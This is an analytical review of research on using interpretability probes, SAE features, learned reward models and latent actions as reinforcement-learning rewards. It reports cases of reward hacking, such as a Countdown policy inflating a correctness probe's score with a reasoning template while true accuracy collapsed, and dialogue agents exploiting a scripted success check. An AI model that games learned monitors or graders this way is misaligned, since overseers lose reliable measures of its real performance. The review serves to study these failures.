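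### Choosing robot movements by SAE reward

A robot usually gets feedback only at the end of a task, when it learns whether it succeeded. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* tested whether SAE features could provide useful feedback along the way. The robot policy was Octo-Base, a diffusion model that turns random noise into a short sequence of movements. Different noise gives different sequences, so a program can draw several candidates, score each by its SAE features and carry out the best-scoring one without changing the policy.

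The features looked suitable for this. They differed between tasks and between phases of a task, and in a small pilot they were associated with success. As mentioned earlier, the selector also raised the SAE reward, but this did not help the robot:

| How the program chose movements | Successes in four episodes |
|---|---|
| Original policy | 4 |
| Manual sampler, no selection | 3 |
| Highest SAE reward | 1 |
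| Highest reward from random features | 1 |
| Random candidate | 1 |

The selector did as badly as the two random controls. If high SAE reward led the robot toward bad movements, the selector should have done worse than random choice. The damage may instead come from the reranking procedure, perhaps because jumping between candidates makes the movement less coherent. In that case, the SAE reward would be useless for choosing movements, but not harmful.

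Four episodes are too few to settle even that. The 95% confidence interval for one success in four episodes extends from under 1% to about 81%. If the original policy and the selector were equally good, five successes would split four to one, in either direction, about 14% of the time. Because the original policy succeeded in all four episodes, the experiment could not have detected an improvement over it.

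*CriticHack* (2026) is a larger test of robot rewards, although its rewards come from learned models that judge the robot's behavior visually, not from the policy's own features. In a drawer-opening task, training on the Robometer reward made the robot succeed more often but also act on the wrong object more often. Five training runs that instead used the simulator's record of task completion raised success at least as much and left wrong-object failures unchanged. The Robometer policies had not moved unusually far from the original, since policies without the problem ended at about the same KL divergence. Robometer would have seemed like a good reward to anyone who measured only the success rate. A robot study of SAE rewards would need more episodes and a count of specific failures.

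### A correctness probe as a selector

Yeung and Ramaswamy's probe, from a student project at Stanford, allows a cleaner test because a program can check every answer exactly. Each problem in the Countdown game gives three or four small numbers and a target, and the model must write an equation that uses each number once to reach the target. Yeung and Ramaswamy trained a 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 that could already answer in the required format, using the exact checker as the reward. After 100 training steps, its accuracy on 50 test problems rose from 28.6% to 53.5%.

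They then fitted the probe to the model's activation at the end of its reasoning, just before the answer. On 406 new problems, its AUROC (ranking accuracy, where 0.5 is chance) was about 0.98. A probe at random points in the reasoning reached only 0.56.

The probe was very useful for selecting answers. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem, and picking the one with the highest probe score raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%. Stopping as soon as an answer scored above 0.95, with a limit of 16 answers, gave 67.5% accuracy and required only 6.3 answers on average. When the system answered only the half of the problems on which the probe was most confident, 98% of its answers were correct. Selection also raised the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter version by 8.6 points.

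Best-of-n selection puts little optimization pressure on the probe. Choosing the best of 16 samples gives a divergence $K$ of only about 1.8, by the best-of-n formula.

### The same probe as the only reward

Next, Yeung and Ramaswamy used the probe's estimate of correctness as the reward and trained for another 100 steps. They logged the exact checker's score but did not use it in training. One run started from the model that had produced the probe's training data, and the other from the version before any reinforcement learning.

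| Step | Probe, first run | Checker, first run | Probe, second run | Checker, second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.452 | 0.572 | 0.471 | 0.298 |
| 20 | 0.561 | 0.582 | 0.863 | 0.190 |
| 40 | 0.687 | 0.528 | 0.957 | 0.215 |
| 60 | 0.947 | 0.385 | 0.990 | 0.203 |
| 99 | 0.991 | 0.321 | 0.990 | 0.166 |

In the first run, the checker's score stayed roughly level for 20 steps and then fell while the probe's score climbed to nearly 1. In the second run, the scores moved apart almost immediately.

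Yeung and Ramaswamy report that accuracy fell from 57% to 32% in the first run, but the true accuracy was probably lower. The checker gives 0.1 to a wrong answer in the right format, and the logged score seems to include this credit. In a separate test, they measured 7.3% accuracy for the second run's model. A model with that accuracy would score 0.166 if every wrong answer earned 0.1, which matches the run's final score. On the same test, which counted only the first answer in each response, the first run's model had 23.6% accuracy, compared with 55.0% before training on the probe.

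They attribute the collapse to a style of reasoning that was correlated with correct answers in the probe's training data. They measured this style by counting how many of seven markers each response contained, such as "step by step", "therefore", numbered steps and claims to have verified the result. Responses from the model that supplied the probe's data averaged 2.0 markers, and the count's correlation with correctness was 0.32. After the second run, responses averaged 4.3 markers and the correlation was 0.03. The share of responses with at least three markers rose from 15% to 100%.

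One of these responses was supposed to make 25 from the numbers 62, 58, 89 and 68. Its answer, (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), has the right form and uses every number once, but it equals 84.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The second run did not start from the comparison model, so some of the difference in style may have existed before that run. The correlation would also tend to shrink once every response contained the template, whatever the probe was measuring. A direct test would be to add the markers to wrong answers and see whether the probe's score rises, but Yeung and Ramaswamy don't report one.

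Their own numbers suggest that the markers alone were not enough to fool the probe. In the comparison model, one in eight wrong answers already had at least three markers. Suppose the probe could not tell those answers from correct ones, and ranked every other pair perfectly. Its AUROC would then be

$$0.875 \times 1 + 0.125 \times 0.5 \approx 0.94$$

The measured value was 0.98, so the probe must have given low scores to many wrong answers that contained the template. The policy probably found something more specific than these seven markers, or training changed the activations that the probe read. The marker counts cover only the second run, in which the policy settled on one answer. In the first run, it learned a different exploit, filling its responses with many answers.

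### Did training make the probe's direction causal?

Before the probe became a reward, steering along its direction worked no better than steering along a random one. Yeung and Ramaswamy repeated this test after the first run and concluded that optimization had made the direction partly causal. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in each test.

| Steering strength | Probe direction, before | Random direction, before | Probe direction, after | Random direction, after |
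|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 56.7 | 63.9 | 25.3 | 21.1 |
| 1.0 | 59.8 | 57.7 | 25.3 | 17.0 |
| 2.0 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 17.5 | 22.7 |

The claim rests on an 8.3-point gap in accuracy after training between steering along the probe's direction and steering along a random direction, both at strength 1.0. Most of that gap comes from the random direction, which lowered accuracy from the unsteered model's 23.7% to 17.0%. Steering along the probe's direction added only 1.6 points to the unsteered score, or one or two correct answers in about 100.

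With about 100 cases, the standard error of such a gap is roughly six points. Before training, steering along the random direction had beaten steering along the probe's direction by 7.2 points at strength 0.5, and they treated that as noise. They also tested another direction related to correctness and found no effect, which they take as evidence that only the optimized direction changed. But the same unsteered model scored 27.8% in that test instead of 23.7%. Results varied by about four points without any steering, so the evidence that the direction became causal is weak.

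The collapse in accuracy is much better supported, because it was large and happened from both starting points. But there was only one run per starting point, and the experiment used one small model, one kind of puzzle and one training algorithm.

### Rewarding a model for correcting false claims

Prasad and colleagues' experiment had a more encouraging result. Their probes flag doubtful claims by Gemma 3 12B and grade its interventions, which are attempts to retract or correct those claims. The questions come from LongFact++, a set of about 20,000 prompts that invite long factual answers in fields such as biology, law and history. Prasad and colleagues trained the probes to imitate a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which labeled the claims and interventions in the training data.

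They used separate probes for retractions and corrections, because a good retraction only has to withdraw the specific claim, while a good correction must also replace it with an accurate one. If $p$ is the relevant probe's estimate that the intervention resolved the problem, the reward is

$$r = r_{\text{legible}} \times r_{\text{on-topic}} \times p$$

The original Gemma model supplies the first two factors by judging the text. Because the factors are multiplied, gibberish that fooled the probe should still receive a low reward. Training also pushed the mix of corrections and retractions toward 60:40, so the policy could not rely entirely on retractions, which are easier.

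After 360 training steps, the full system had 58% fewer hallucinations (false claims presented as fact) than the original model. In this system, the model writes 32 possible interventions for each flagged claim, and the probes help choose one to insert into the answer. The table compares the full system with simpler versions.

| System | Reduction in hallucinations |
|---|---|
| Trained model alone | 10% |
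| Original model, with monitoring and inserted interventions | about 31% |
| Trained model, with interventions kept separate from the answer | 31% |
| Full system, with the best of 32 interventions inserted | 58% |

Prasad and colleagues divide the 58% into three parts. Ten points come from the trained model making fewer false claims by default. Another 35 come from inserting interventions into the answer as the model writes it, which reduces false claims in the rest of the answer. The remaining 13 come from interventions that resolve the claims they address. A false claim can stay in the answer and still count as resolved if the model corrects or withdraws it immediately afterward.

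More than half of the 58% reduction doesn't depend on using probes as a reward. The original model reached about 31% with the same monitoring and inserted interventions, but no additional training. Training and choosing among 32 interventions together added about 27 points. Using the trained model without the monitoring system would give only the 10% reduction.

The monitoring system caught only 56% of the false claims that the trained model made. The model properly corrected 22% of the claims it caught and retracted 36%, which left 42% unresolved. According to Gemini, about 15% of the claims flagged as false were supported.

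Despite these limits, the results show no sign of the collapse seen in Countdown. As training continued, Gemini judged more interventions successful, and the rate of good corrections was still rising at step 360. The trained model averaged 63.4 claims per answer, compared with 63.6 originally, so it hadn't reduced its errors by making fewer claims. Its scores on standard tests were similar to the original model's, and the largest drop was on MMLU, from 69.2 to 67.2. When Gemini compared 1,000 pairs of answers for overall quality, it preferred the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time.

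The probes also remained useful under stronger selection than in Countdown. When they were used to choose among interventions from the original model, the success rate kept rising as the number of candidates increased to 256. At 256 candidates, it was nearly 15 percentage points higher than when Gemma graded the candidates in text.

The probes apparently remained useful after training too. Prasad and colleagues used them to choose among 32 interventions, once with activations from the original model and once with those from the trained model. The rates of successful corrections and retractions were essentially the same both times. This comparison comes from a single training run and tests only whether the probes still pick good interventions, not whether a score of 0.9 still means a 90% chance of success.

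A bigger weakness is that Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final grades, with largely the same prompts and tools. If the probes learned some of Gemini's mistakes, the policy could exploit them and its grades would still improve. Prasad and colleagues checked many labels by hand, which reduces this concern. They also report that, in rare cases, repeated or severe interventions pushed the model so far off-distribution that its answer broke down.

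All seven researchers work at Goodfire, an interpretability company with a commercial interest in showing that its methods can improve models. On the company's website, Prasad and colleagues present the work as the first concrete demonstration of "intentional design", Goodfire's disputed program for guiding training with interpretability. To their credit, they published the comparisons that show how much of the 58% comes from monitoring and inserted interventions. The result would be more convincing if another group replicated it.

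### Why did one probe fail and the other hold up?

The two experiments differ in many ways, and neither group isolated the cause.

| | Countdown | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 0.5 billion parameters | 12 billion parameters |
| AUROC of the reward probes | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Probe training data | Solutions to one kind of puzzle, labeled by an exact checker | Interventions on many subjects, labeled by Gemini |
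| Model copy that the probe reads | Latest version, reloaded each round | Original model, never updated |
| Other factors in the reward | None | Legibility and relevance |
| Training steps | 100 | 360 |

The probe with the higher AUROC was the one that failed. AUROC measures only how well a probe ranks responses like those in the training data, so it is a poor guide to whether the probe will withstand optimization.

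Shorter training doesn't explain the better result either, because the Countdown probe was already failing by step 60 and Gemma trained for 360 steps. But step counts don't measure optimization pressure consistently, because models of different sizes, trained with different algorithms, can change by very different amounts in one step. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that their policy might learn to evade the probes with further training.

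The choice of model copy could matter. Gemma's copy was fixed, so only different text could raise the reward, but in Countdown the copy changed along with the policy, so the same text could score higher later in training. That would not directly reward the policy for changing its activations, because the training algorithm compares each response with others to the same problem, all scored by the same copy. If every score rises equally, no response gains an advantage.

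A fixed copy would also process the reasoning template, so it might be just as easy to exploit. Scoring the final Countdown responses with the copy from step 0 would test this. If the scores were still near 0.99, the text alone would explain the failure. If they were much lower, the reloaded copy would be partly responsible. Yeung and Ramaswamy report no such comparison.

The probes' training data may have mattered more. Yeung and Ramaswamy point out that their probe was never trained on contrasting examples, such as correct solutions without the usual style and wrong ones with it. They suggest rewriting solutions in neutral prose before training the probe but did not try it. The probes for false claims were trained on both good and bad interventions across a wide range of subjects. Nobody has measured whether style predicted success in those data, so the data may have had the same weakness.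 The legibility and relevance factors would not have detected it, because a clear, relevant correction can still be false.

The tasks also differ in how easily the policy can earn reward honestly. To improve at Countdown, a model has to find more correct equations, which is hard for such a small model, and it gets no credit for admitting that it can't find one. But a model that has made a false claim can withdraw it. Most claims that the monitor flags are false, so withdrawing them is usually right, and the easiest way to satisfy the probe may also be a real improvement. This fits Prasad and colleagues' interpretation that their policy found it easier to learn the intended behavior than to evade the probe.

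Of these explanations, the difference in tasks seems the most convincing, but it is untested. Researchers could test it with few resources on Countdown by repeating the run with a fixed copy, a probe trained on neutral prose, or a reward for declining to answer, changing only one of these at a time. Yeung and Ramaswamy found that multiplying the probe's score by the exact checker's prevented the collapse. But that doesn't explain the result with Gemma, whose reward contained no direct check on whether a claim was true.

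### A reward model built from SAE features

A probe gives one score, and a person can't easily tell which parts of the activation produced it. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi et al., 2026) introduces SARM (sparse autoencoder-enhanced reward model), which is instead built from features that people can inspect.

They first trained an SAE on a middle layer of Llama 3, using activations from the last token of each sentence so that the features would represent more than single words. They then discarded the later layers and added a weight for each feature. If $z_i$ is the value of feature $i$ at the end of a response and $w_i$ is its weight, the reward is

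$$r = \sum_i w_i z_i$$

Training on about 80,000 pairs of preferred and rejected responses set the weights and adjusted the layers below the SAE, but left the SAE's encoder fixed. GPT-4o then labeled the features based on text that activated them. For example, a feature labeled as harmful actions and advice has a negative weight, and one labeled as calculations and programming has a positive weight.

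On RewardBench 2, which tests how well reward models identify better responses, the largest SARM scored 73.6, ahead of GPT-4.1 at 72.3 and the best open model of similar size in the comparison at 71.8. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the trained SAE encoder with a randomly initialized layer, the score fell to 68.4. The SAE's features therefore helped, but the model kept most of its score without them.

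To test control, they multiplied the weight of one safety-related feature by a constant. Rewards rose for preferred responses to safety questions and barely changed for other responses, which shows that the feature is active mainly where they wanted it to be. The increase follows from the formula, because changing $w_i$ by $\delta$ changes the reward of any fixed response by exactly $\delta z_i$. The test doesn't measure what a policy would write to earn the larger reward.

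Zhang and colleagues did not optimize any policy against SARM. They used it only to score existing responses, much as the Countdown probe was used before it became a reward. In an extended version of the paper, they acknowledge as a limitation that SAE training doesn't guarantee features that match the concepts people want.

One of the SARM examples shows how a policy might exploit such a mismatch. A feature labeled as ethical considerations has one of the larger positive weights among the examples. It activates on advice never to ask for sensitive information by email, but also on "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." SARM uses only the features at the last token of a response, so the ending may strongly influence the score. A policy trained on SARM might learn to add polite closing sentences and collect a reward meant for ethical conduct.

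This is only a prediction, and other features might offset the gain. But SARM's score also has no upper limit, unlike a probe's, so a single misread feature could outweigh everything else in the sum.

Yeung and Ramaswamy list a reward based on a single SAE feature as an open question, and note that such features often have a clearer causal role than a probe's direction. That could make them safer rewards, but a feature that affects behavior when amplified can still be an inaccurate measure of what a text contains. An experiment similar to the Countdown one, with an SAE feature replacing the probe and an exact checker recording the true score, would test this directly.

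## What has reinforcement learning with learned latent actions shown?

Latent actions are learned codes that a decoder turns into text or movement. In early dialogue systems, they kept replies readable where ordinary reinforcement learning made them incomprehensible. In a recent test with larger models, they raised scores by about four percentage points, but the judge that gave the scores also supplied the training reward. Decoders limit reward exploitation because they mostly produce outputs like those in their training data, but they don't correct a faulty reward and can fail on codes that were rare or absent in training.

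### Learning codes from what happened next

*Learning to Act Without Actions* (Schmidt and Jiang, 2023) introduced latent action policies (LAPO), a method that learns from video game recordings without data on which buttons the player pressed.

LAPO starts with two networks. An *inverse model* $I$ takes two successive frames, $o_t$ and $o_{t+1}$, and outputs a code $z_t$. A *forward model* $F$ then tries to predict the later frame from the earlier one and the code:

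$$z_t = I(o_t, o_{t+1}), \qquad \hat{o}_{t+1} = F(o_t, z_t)$$

Training adjusts both networks to reduce the prediction error $\lVert \hat{o}_{t+1} - o_{t+1} \rVert^2$. The inverse model could reduce this error trivially by copying the whole later frame into the code, so LAPO limits how much information a code can hold. The forward model already has the earlier frame, so the code only needs to describe what changed. In many games, the player's action describes the change very compactly.

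A policy has to act before the later frame exists, so LAPO trains it to predict the code from the earlier frame alone, which amounts to imitating the recorded player. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy to earn more reward, and a small network learns to translate codes into button presses. Across 16 games, this matched the recorded expert's performance within 4 million frames of play. A policy trained from scratch reached 44% of the expert's performance in the same number of frames.

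For text, the next token takes the place of the later frame, and the forward model is a text generator.

### The same reward with very different language

Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi (2019), in *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents*, used latent actions for dialogue before LAPO. The usual approach treats every word as an action, but their policy chose one code for a whole reply, which a decoder turned into words. Each code had 10 symbols, each with 20 possible values, which allows about 10 trillion combinations. Reinforcement learning adjusted only the network that chose the code and left the decoder fixed.

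In one task, the system helped users with requests such as finding a train. A script checked whether the system had provided everything the user asked for, and the success rate was both the reward and the test score. The table also gives two measures of language quality. Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts human replies, so lower is better. BLEU measures how closely the model's replies match the wording of human ones, so higher is better.

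| System | Success rate | Perplexity | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level, before reinforcement learning | 60.96% | 3.98 | 18.9 |
| Word-level, after | 79.07% | 17.11 | 1.4 |
| Latent actions, before | 57.36% | 4.05 | 19.1 |
| Latent actions, after | 79.2% | 5.22 | 12.8 |

Judged by reward alone, the two trained systems looked equally good. But the word-level system had learned to exploit the script by stringing together train numbers, days and places, while the latent-action system gave more information than before in ordinary sentences. The latent-action system's BLEU score still fell by a third, so the fixed decoder did not fully preserve the original language. Zhao and colleagues also mixed ordinary training on human replies into the word-level system's reinforcement learning. This improved its language but limited its success rate.

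In the other task, the system negotiated with a simulated partner over books, hats and balls. After word-level training, it used only 5 different replies across all the test scenarios, down from 109. It had learned to keep insisting on the hat and the ball until the partner gave in. The latent-action system went from 58 different replies to 202 and earned nearly as much reward, 7.27 compared with 7.61.

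The latent-action system used a wider range of strategies, such as asking what the partner wanted, but these still included insisting on key objects. The results therefore don't fully support Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that the system found new strategies instead of exploiting the simulator. Both systems were also tested against the same simulated partner they had trained with, so their rewards don't show how well either would negotiate with people.

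### Latent actions in larger language models

*Controlling Large Language Model with Latent Action* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied the inverse-model approach to a modern language model, Llama 3.1 8B. Its method, CoLA, chooses a code for each token instead of each reply. Jia and colleagues report that reinforcement learning with CoLA improved performance on agent tasks without degrading the model's existing abilities, as their baseline did.

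Li and colleagues extended CoLA to models that discuss images, using the 128 codes described earlier. The original model processes the image and the text so far. A small network then combines the result with the chosen code, and the model's output layer turns its output into a score for each token. The code therefore enters after nearly all of the model's computation, much like the last-layer steering vector that mostly promoted the word "To". The code affects later tokens only through the text already written.

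At test time, the generator always outputs the highest-scoring token for the chosen code, so the policy can reach at most 128 different tokens at any point. The same code can produce different tokens in different contexts, which makes this limit less severe than it sounds. Results were also almost the same with 64 or 256 codes.

Li and colleagues compared latent actions with token-level training on two tasks: playing a character who comments on an image, and giving advice suited to a particular user. A language model graded each response alongside a reference response. The table gives the average grade as a percentage of the reference's, averaged over four reinforcement learning algorithms. The models have 3 billion and 7 billion parameters.

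| Test set | 3B, tokens | 3B, latent actions | 7B, tokens | 7B, latent actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing, similar to training | 85.5 | 94.6 | 89.3 | 91.8 |
| Role-playing, unlike training | 80.6 | 90.5 | 84.9 | 86.0 |
| Personal advice, similar to training | 84.1 | 87.4 | 85.5 | 90.0 |
| Personal advice, unlike training | 83.6 | 83.7 | 83.9 | 85.1 |

The overall gain was 4 points, with 5.6 for the smaller model and 2.4 for the larger. On data unlike the training set, the larger model gained only a little over one point. Latent actions scored higher in 29 of the 32 comparisons, tied in one and scored lower in two.

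A more serious problem is that the same judge, the large language model Qwen3-235B, provided both the training reward and the test grades, using the same prompts. Token-level training used the same reward, so neither method had privileged access to the judge. But if the latent-action policy was better at finding responses that this judge overrates, its test scores would rise even if its responses were no better. Earlier work had found that grades from these prompts agreed well with human judgments, but as with the Countdown probe, good agreement on ordinary responses doesn't guarantee it after training has optimized for the grade.

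Latent actions also made the policy's responses during training more varied. With the GRPO algorithm on the role-playing task, the average similarity between two responses to the same prompt fell from about 0.93 to 0.80. Li and colleagues see this variety as an advantage, because training can only reinforce good responses that the policy tries. But variety also makes the policy more likely to find responses that merely fool the judge, and training reinforces those too. Grades from people, or from a judge not used in training, would help show whether the responses improved or only fooled the judge.

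Reinforcement learning may not be responsible for the whole gain either. The latent-action system has extra layers and went through additional training on images and text. To check whether the additional data alone helped, Li and colleagues trained the original models on it and found no consistent improvement. But their main results don't include a score for the latent-action system before reinforcement learning, so they don't show how much reinforcement learning improved it.

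### Why a decoder can limit exploitation

A policy that writes one token at a time can produce any string, including strings that nobody would write but that get a high reward. If the policy chooses latent codes instead, it is limited to the outputs its decoder can generate from those codes. This rules out most of the nonsense if the decoder learned from human text or successful robot movements.

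Zhou, Bajracharya and Held (2020), in *PLAS*, used this restriction for robots that learn from a fixed set of recordings and can't try anything new during training. In such systems, a critic estimates the total future reward $Q(s, a)$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$. Training moves this estimate toward

$$r + \gamma\, Q(s', \pi(s'))$$

where $r$ is the recorded reward, $s'$ is the next state, $\pi(s')$ is the action the policy would take there, and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards. If the recordings contain no action like $\pi(s')$ in state $s'$, the critic may greatly overestimate its value, and no data will correct the mistake. The policy then learns to prefer that action, and the error spreads to the estimates for earlier states.

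PLAS trains a decoder to turn a state and a list of random numbers, drawn from a standard normal distribution, into an action like the recorded ones. The policy then chooses the numbers, but each must lie between −2 and 2, a range that covers about 95% of the values used in training. In tests with a simulated walking robot, the PLAS critic showed no significant bias, while the critic of a competing method that penalized unusual actions greatly overestimated values. Zhou and colleagues also trained a real robot to slide its gripper along the edge of a cloth. PLAS performed about as well as the expert policy that had supplied some of the recordings. A standard algorithm that did not restrict the policy this way did worse than imitating the recordings.

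Zhou and colleagues also let the policy leave the decoder's range by shifting each part of the decoded action by up to $\varepsilon$, where actions range from −1 to 1. With mediocre recordings of a simulated hopping robot, the score was 32.9 without any shift, 35.5 with $\varepsilon = 0.05$, 17.5 with 0.1 and 2.5 with 0.2. For a walking robot, the score rose from 44.6 without any shift to 66.9 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, then fell at larger values. Staying close to the recordings thus prevented some failures but also ruled out some better movements.

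A fixed decoder also makes it easier to control how far training moves the policy. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Online Reinforcement Learning*, use the fact that passing two distributions through the same decoder can't make them easier to tell apart. If $p$ and $q$ are two policies' distributions over codes in some state, and $g(p)$ and $g(q)$ are the resulting distributions over actions, then

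$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(g(p), g(q)\big) \le D_{\mathrm{TV}}(p, q)$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. The same rule holds for the KL divergence. Li and colleagues penalized their policy for moving away from its initial distribution over codes, which also limited how far the text could change. Since the initial policy imitated codes inferred from real data, the penalty kept the policy close to that data.

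### Exploits that remain within the decoder's range

Realistic outputs can still earn undeserved reward. *LASER* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a simple simulation in which an agent has to go around a wall to reach a target. An agent trained on recordings and restricted to actions like the recorded ones moved up to the wall and got stuck there. The policy had successfully optimized the critic's estimates, but the action the critic rated highest was not a good one.

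Their remedy rewards the policy for keeping its choices varied. For a fixed critic, the best policy then chooses each allowed code $z$ with a probability density proportional to

$$e^{\,Q(s,z)/\alpha}$$

where a larger $\alpha$ produces more variety. Suppose the estimated value is 10 for 1% of the codes, because of an error, and 9 for the rest. A policy that simply maximizes the estimate always picks from the faulty 1%. With $\alpha = 1$, the new policy picks from it only about 2.7% of the time, because

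$$\frac{0.01\,e^{10}}{0.01\,e^{10} + 0.99\,e^{9}} \approx 0.027$$

But if the error raises the estimate to 20, the share becomes 99.8%. So the method protects against false peaks that are narrow and not too high, but does little against large errors.

In the simulation, the added variety also improved the critic, and the agent found its way around the wall. Across 40 harder simulated tasks, LASER performed better overall than the methods it was compared with. All these tasks had a correct reward, so the policy was exploiting errors in the critic's estimates of it. Added variety won't fix a faulty reward from a probe or a language model, because even a perfect critic will learn to predict the reward it is given.

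### Codes that the decoder can't handle

A decoder may fail on codes unlike those it was trained on. Zhao and colleagues found that continuous codes worked worse than codes made of symbols, and that reinforcement learning with continuous codes was often unstable. They suspect that the policy chose codes that the decoder's training had not covered. A policy that chooses symbols from a fixed list can't pick one outside the list, although a new combination of symbols might still make the decoder fail.

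The limit in PLAS reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because it applies to each number separately. In a code of 12 numbers, for example, the policy may set every number to 2, which makes the sum of their squares 48. For codes drawn at random from the training distribution, this sum averages 12 and reaches 48 only about three times in a million. The decoder has therefore had almost no training on codes this extreme, even though every number is within its limit.

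Mismatches can appear before reinforcement learning starts. Many decoders train on codes from a network that takes the outcome as input, such as the inverse model, but later receive codes from a policy without access to the outcome. When Zhao and colleagues trained a decoder this way with continuous codes, its perplexity on the negotiation data was about 110,000. Perplexity fell to 5.35 when they trained the decoder on codes from the same network that would later choose them.

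Lyu, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *LAFP*, identified one cause of such mismatches in the same 16 video games that LAPO used. Their baseline policy learns to predict codes by minimizing squared error, which pushes it toward the average of the codes it might see. Suppose half the recorded players dodge an obstacle to the left (code −1) and half to the right (code 1). The policy will predict 0, a code that no recording produced and that may correspond to walking straight into the obstacle.

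Lyu and colleagues tested how much this mattered by giving the baseline policy a decoder trained only on the inverse model's codes. Its average success rate was 44.6%, compared with 53.9% when the decoder had trained on the policy's own codes. In one game, success fell from 83.2% to 12.2%. Their method, LAFP, samples from the range of plausible codes instead of predicting the average. It achieved 62.6% with either decoder.

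LAFP also performed worse when Lyu and colleagues trained the policy and decoder together in the final stage. Average success dropped to 50.6%, and in two games it fell to zero. In one of those games, LAFP had succeeded 73.6% of the time with a fixed policy. These experiments used only imitation, so no reward pushed the policy toward unusual codes. Reinforcement learning could make such mismatches more common if unusual codes happened to earn more reward.

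Retraining the decoder can also make a policy's existing codes obsolete. Zhang, Wan and colleagues alternate between improving the policy with a fixed decoder and retraining the decoder on the improved actions, because a permanently fixed decoder limits what the policy can achieve. After each round, they reset the policy so that the new decoder won't receive codes chosen for the old one. Retraining suits their setting, where the robot learns from scratch with a reliable reward. With a faulty reward, the decoder would learn to reproduce actions that exploit it, and would no longer keep the policy close to the original data.

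### Codes with unstable or irrelevant meanings

The same code can stand for different actions in different states. The forward model receives both the current frame and the code, so training doesn't require a code to mean the same thing everywhere. LAPO encourages consistency by making the inverse model reuse a limited set of codes, but this works only partly. In one game, Schmidt and Jiang found four separate clusters of codes for each true action.

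They also trained a network to translate codes into button presses without using the game's current state. With fewer than 256 labeled examples, it matched a policy trained from scratch for 4 million steps. But as more examples were added, performance leveled off below what further training in the game achieved. Schmidt and Jiang think this is because a code alone doesn't always determine the action. A log of chosen codes would have the same weakness, since "code 17" might mean different actions in different states.

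Codes can also capture things the agent didn't cause. In games that show only part of the level, moving reveals new scenery. The forward model can't predict this scenery from the earlier frame, so the inverse model puts some of it into the code. In those games, the codes formed fragmented clusters that matched the true actions less clearly.

Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025) analyze this problem with a linear model in *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?* and connect it to principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. Suppose the agent's action changes one part of the image with a variance of 1, and independent background motion changes another part with a variance of 9. If the code can hold only one number, recording the action leaves an error of 9, while recording the background leaves an error of 1. Training therefore favors a code that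 contains nothing about the action.

Experiments confirm that background motion interferes with learning latent actions. Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, found that LAPO had difficulty learning useful codes when the background changed in ways correlated with the actions. A modified version, LAOM, doubled performance but still fell short of results without distractions. Providing the true actions for 2.5% of the data during code learning improved performance significantly. Lyu and colleagues, who had action labels for about 10% of their data, likewise found that using the labels at this stage raised LAFP's average success from 52.3% to 62.6%.

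A problem similar to background motion could arise in language models, because much of the variation in text comes from topic, spelling and sentence structure. Codes trained to predict tokens may mostly capture these differences, even if the person training the policy cares about honesty or tone.

### How latent actions compare with SAE features

Training ties latent actions to what happens next, while SAE features only have to reconstruct activations. *LASER* (Allshire, Martín-Martín and colleagues, 2021), a robot method unrelated to the other method of that name, strengthens this tie, for example, by also training a network to predict the robot's next state from its current state and the code. This encourages similar codes to have similar effects in similar states.

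Latent actions also have an advantage for control because the decoder is trained on the codes themselves. Steering with SAE features usually pushes activations to values that never occur naturally, sometimes along dozens of directions at once. A latent-action policy can still pair a familiar code with an unfamiliar context, but it starts from pairings found in real data. There is no comparable dataset of a language model running normally with its features amplified.

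Learned latent actions also have drawbacks. Li and colleagues needed 14 million images and a billion tokens of accompanying text, plus text-only data, to learn their 128 codes. Without the text-only data, the smaller model's average score fell from 89.3 to 86.5, with the largest drop on role-playing data unlike the training set. The codes also limit the policy to behavior that the decoder can produce, while SAE features can push a model into behavior outside its usual range, which can help or harm.

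SAE features remain more useful than latent actions for studying an existing model. Researchers can find them without changing the model, and they describe, though imperfectly, activations that the model already computes. Latent actions belong to a new system built around the model. In Li and colleagues' design, the policy uses eight transformer layers of its own to select a code, so even a perfect description of all 128 codes would not explain how it selects one.

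Codes can work well for control without being interpretable. Li and colleagues list the lack of interpretability as a limitation and say it is unclear which concepts their codes capture. LAPO provides more direct evidence, because its policies performed well even in the games where the codes formed fragmented clusters and people would struggle to name them.

People could label latent actions as they label SAE features, but the labels would need the same kind of testing. Researchers could insert a code into many contexts where the policy would not have chosen it and check whether the label predicts how the text changes. In LAPO's games, they can compare each code with the button the player pressed. Ordinary text has no such record of the writer's choices, so a plausible label for a text code would be much harder to confirm.

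None of these studies trained the same policy with the same reward once on SAE features and once on latent actions. The argument that latent actions are better suited to control therefore rests on how latent actions are trained and on separate experiments.

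## How have optimizers exploited simplified models in other fields?

Researchers in other fields have often optimized over a simplified model and then tested the result on the real system. In a simulation of a video game, an agent learned to survive by stopping the monsters from shooting, which it could not do in the real game. Searches for new drugs chose codes that rarely decoded to usable molecules. Poker programs became easier to beat as they approached the best strategy for a simplified version of poker. Later machine-learning methods avoid several of these problems. In an older case from spacecraft engineering, a controller did harm because of what its model left out but, unlike the optimizers above, gained nothing from the error.

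### An agent that trained inside a learned simulator

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent to dodge fireballs that monsters shoot from across a room in the video game Doom. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and the task counts as solved at an average score of 750.

Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games played with random actions, then trained one network to compress each frame into a code of 64 numbers. A second network learned to predict the next code and whether the player would die, and served as the simulator. An evolutionary algorithm then adjusted a controller with only 1,088 parameters to survive longer, using only simulated games and never the real one.

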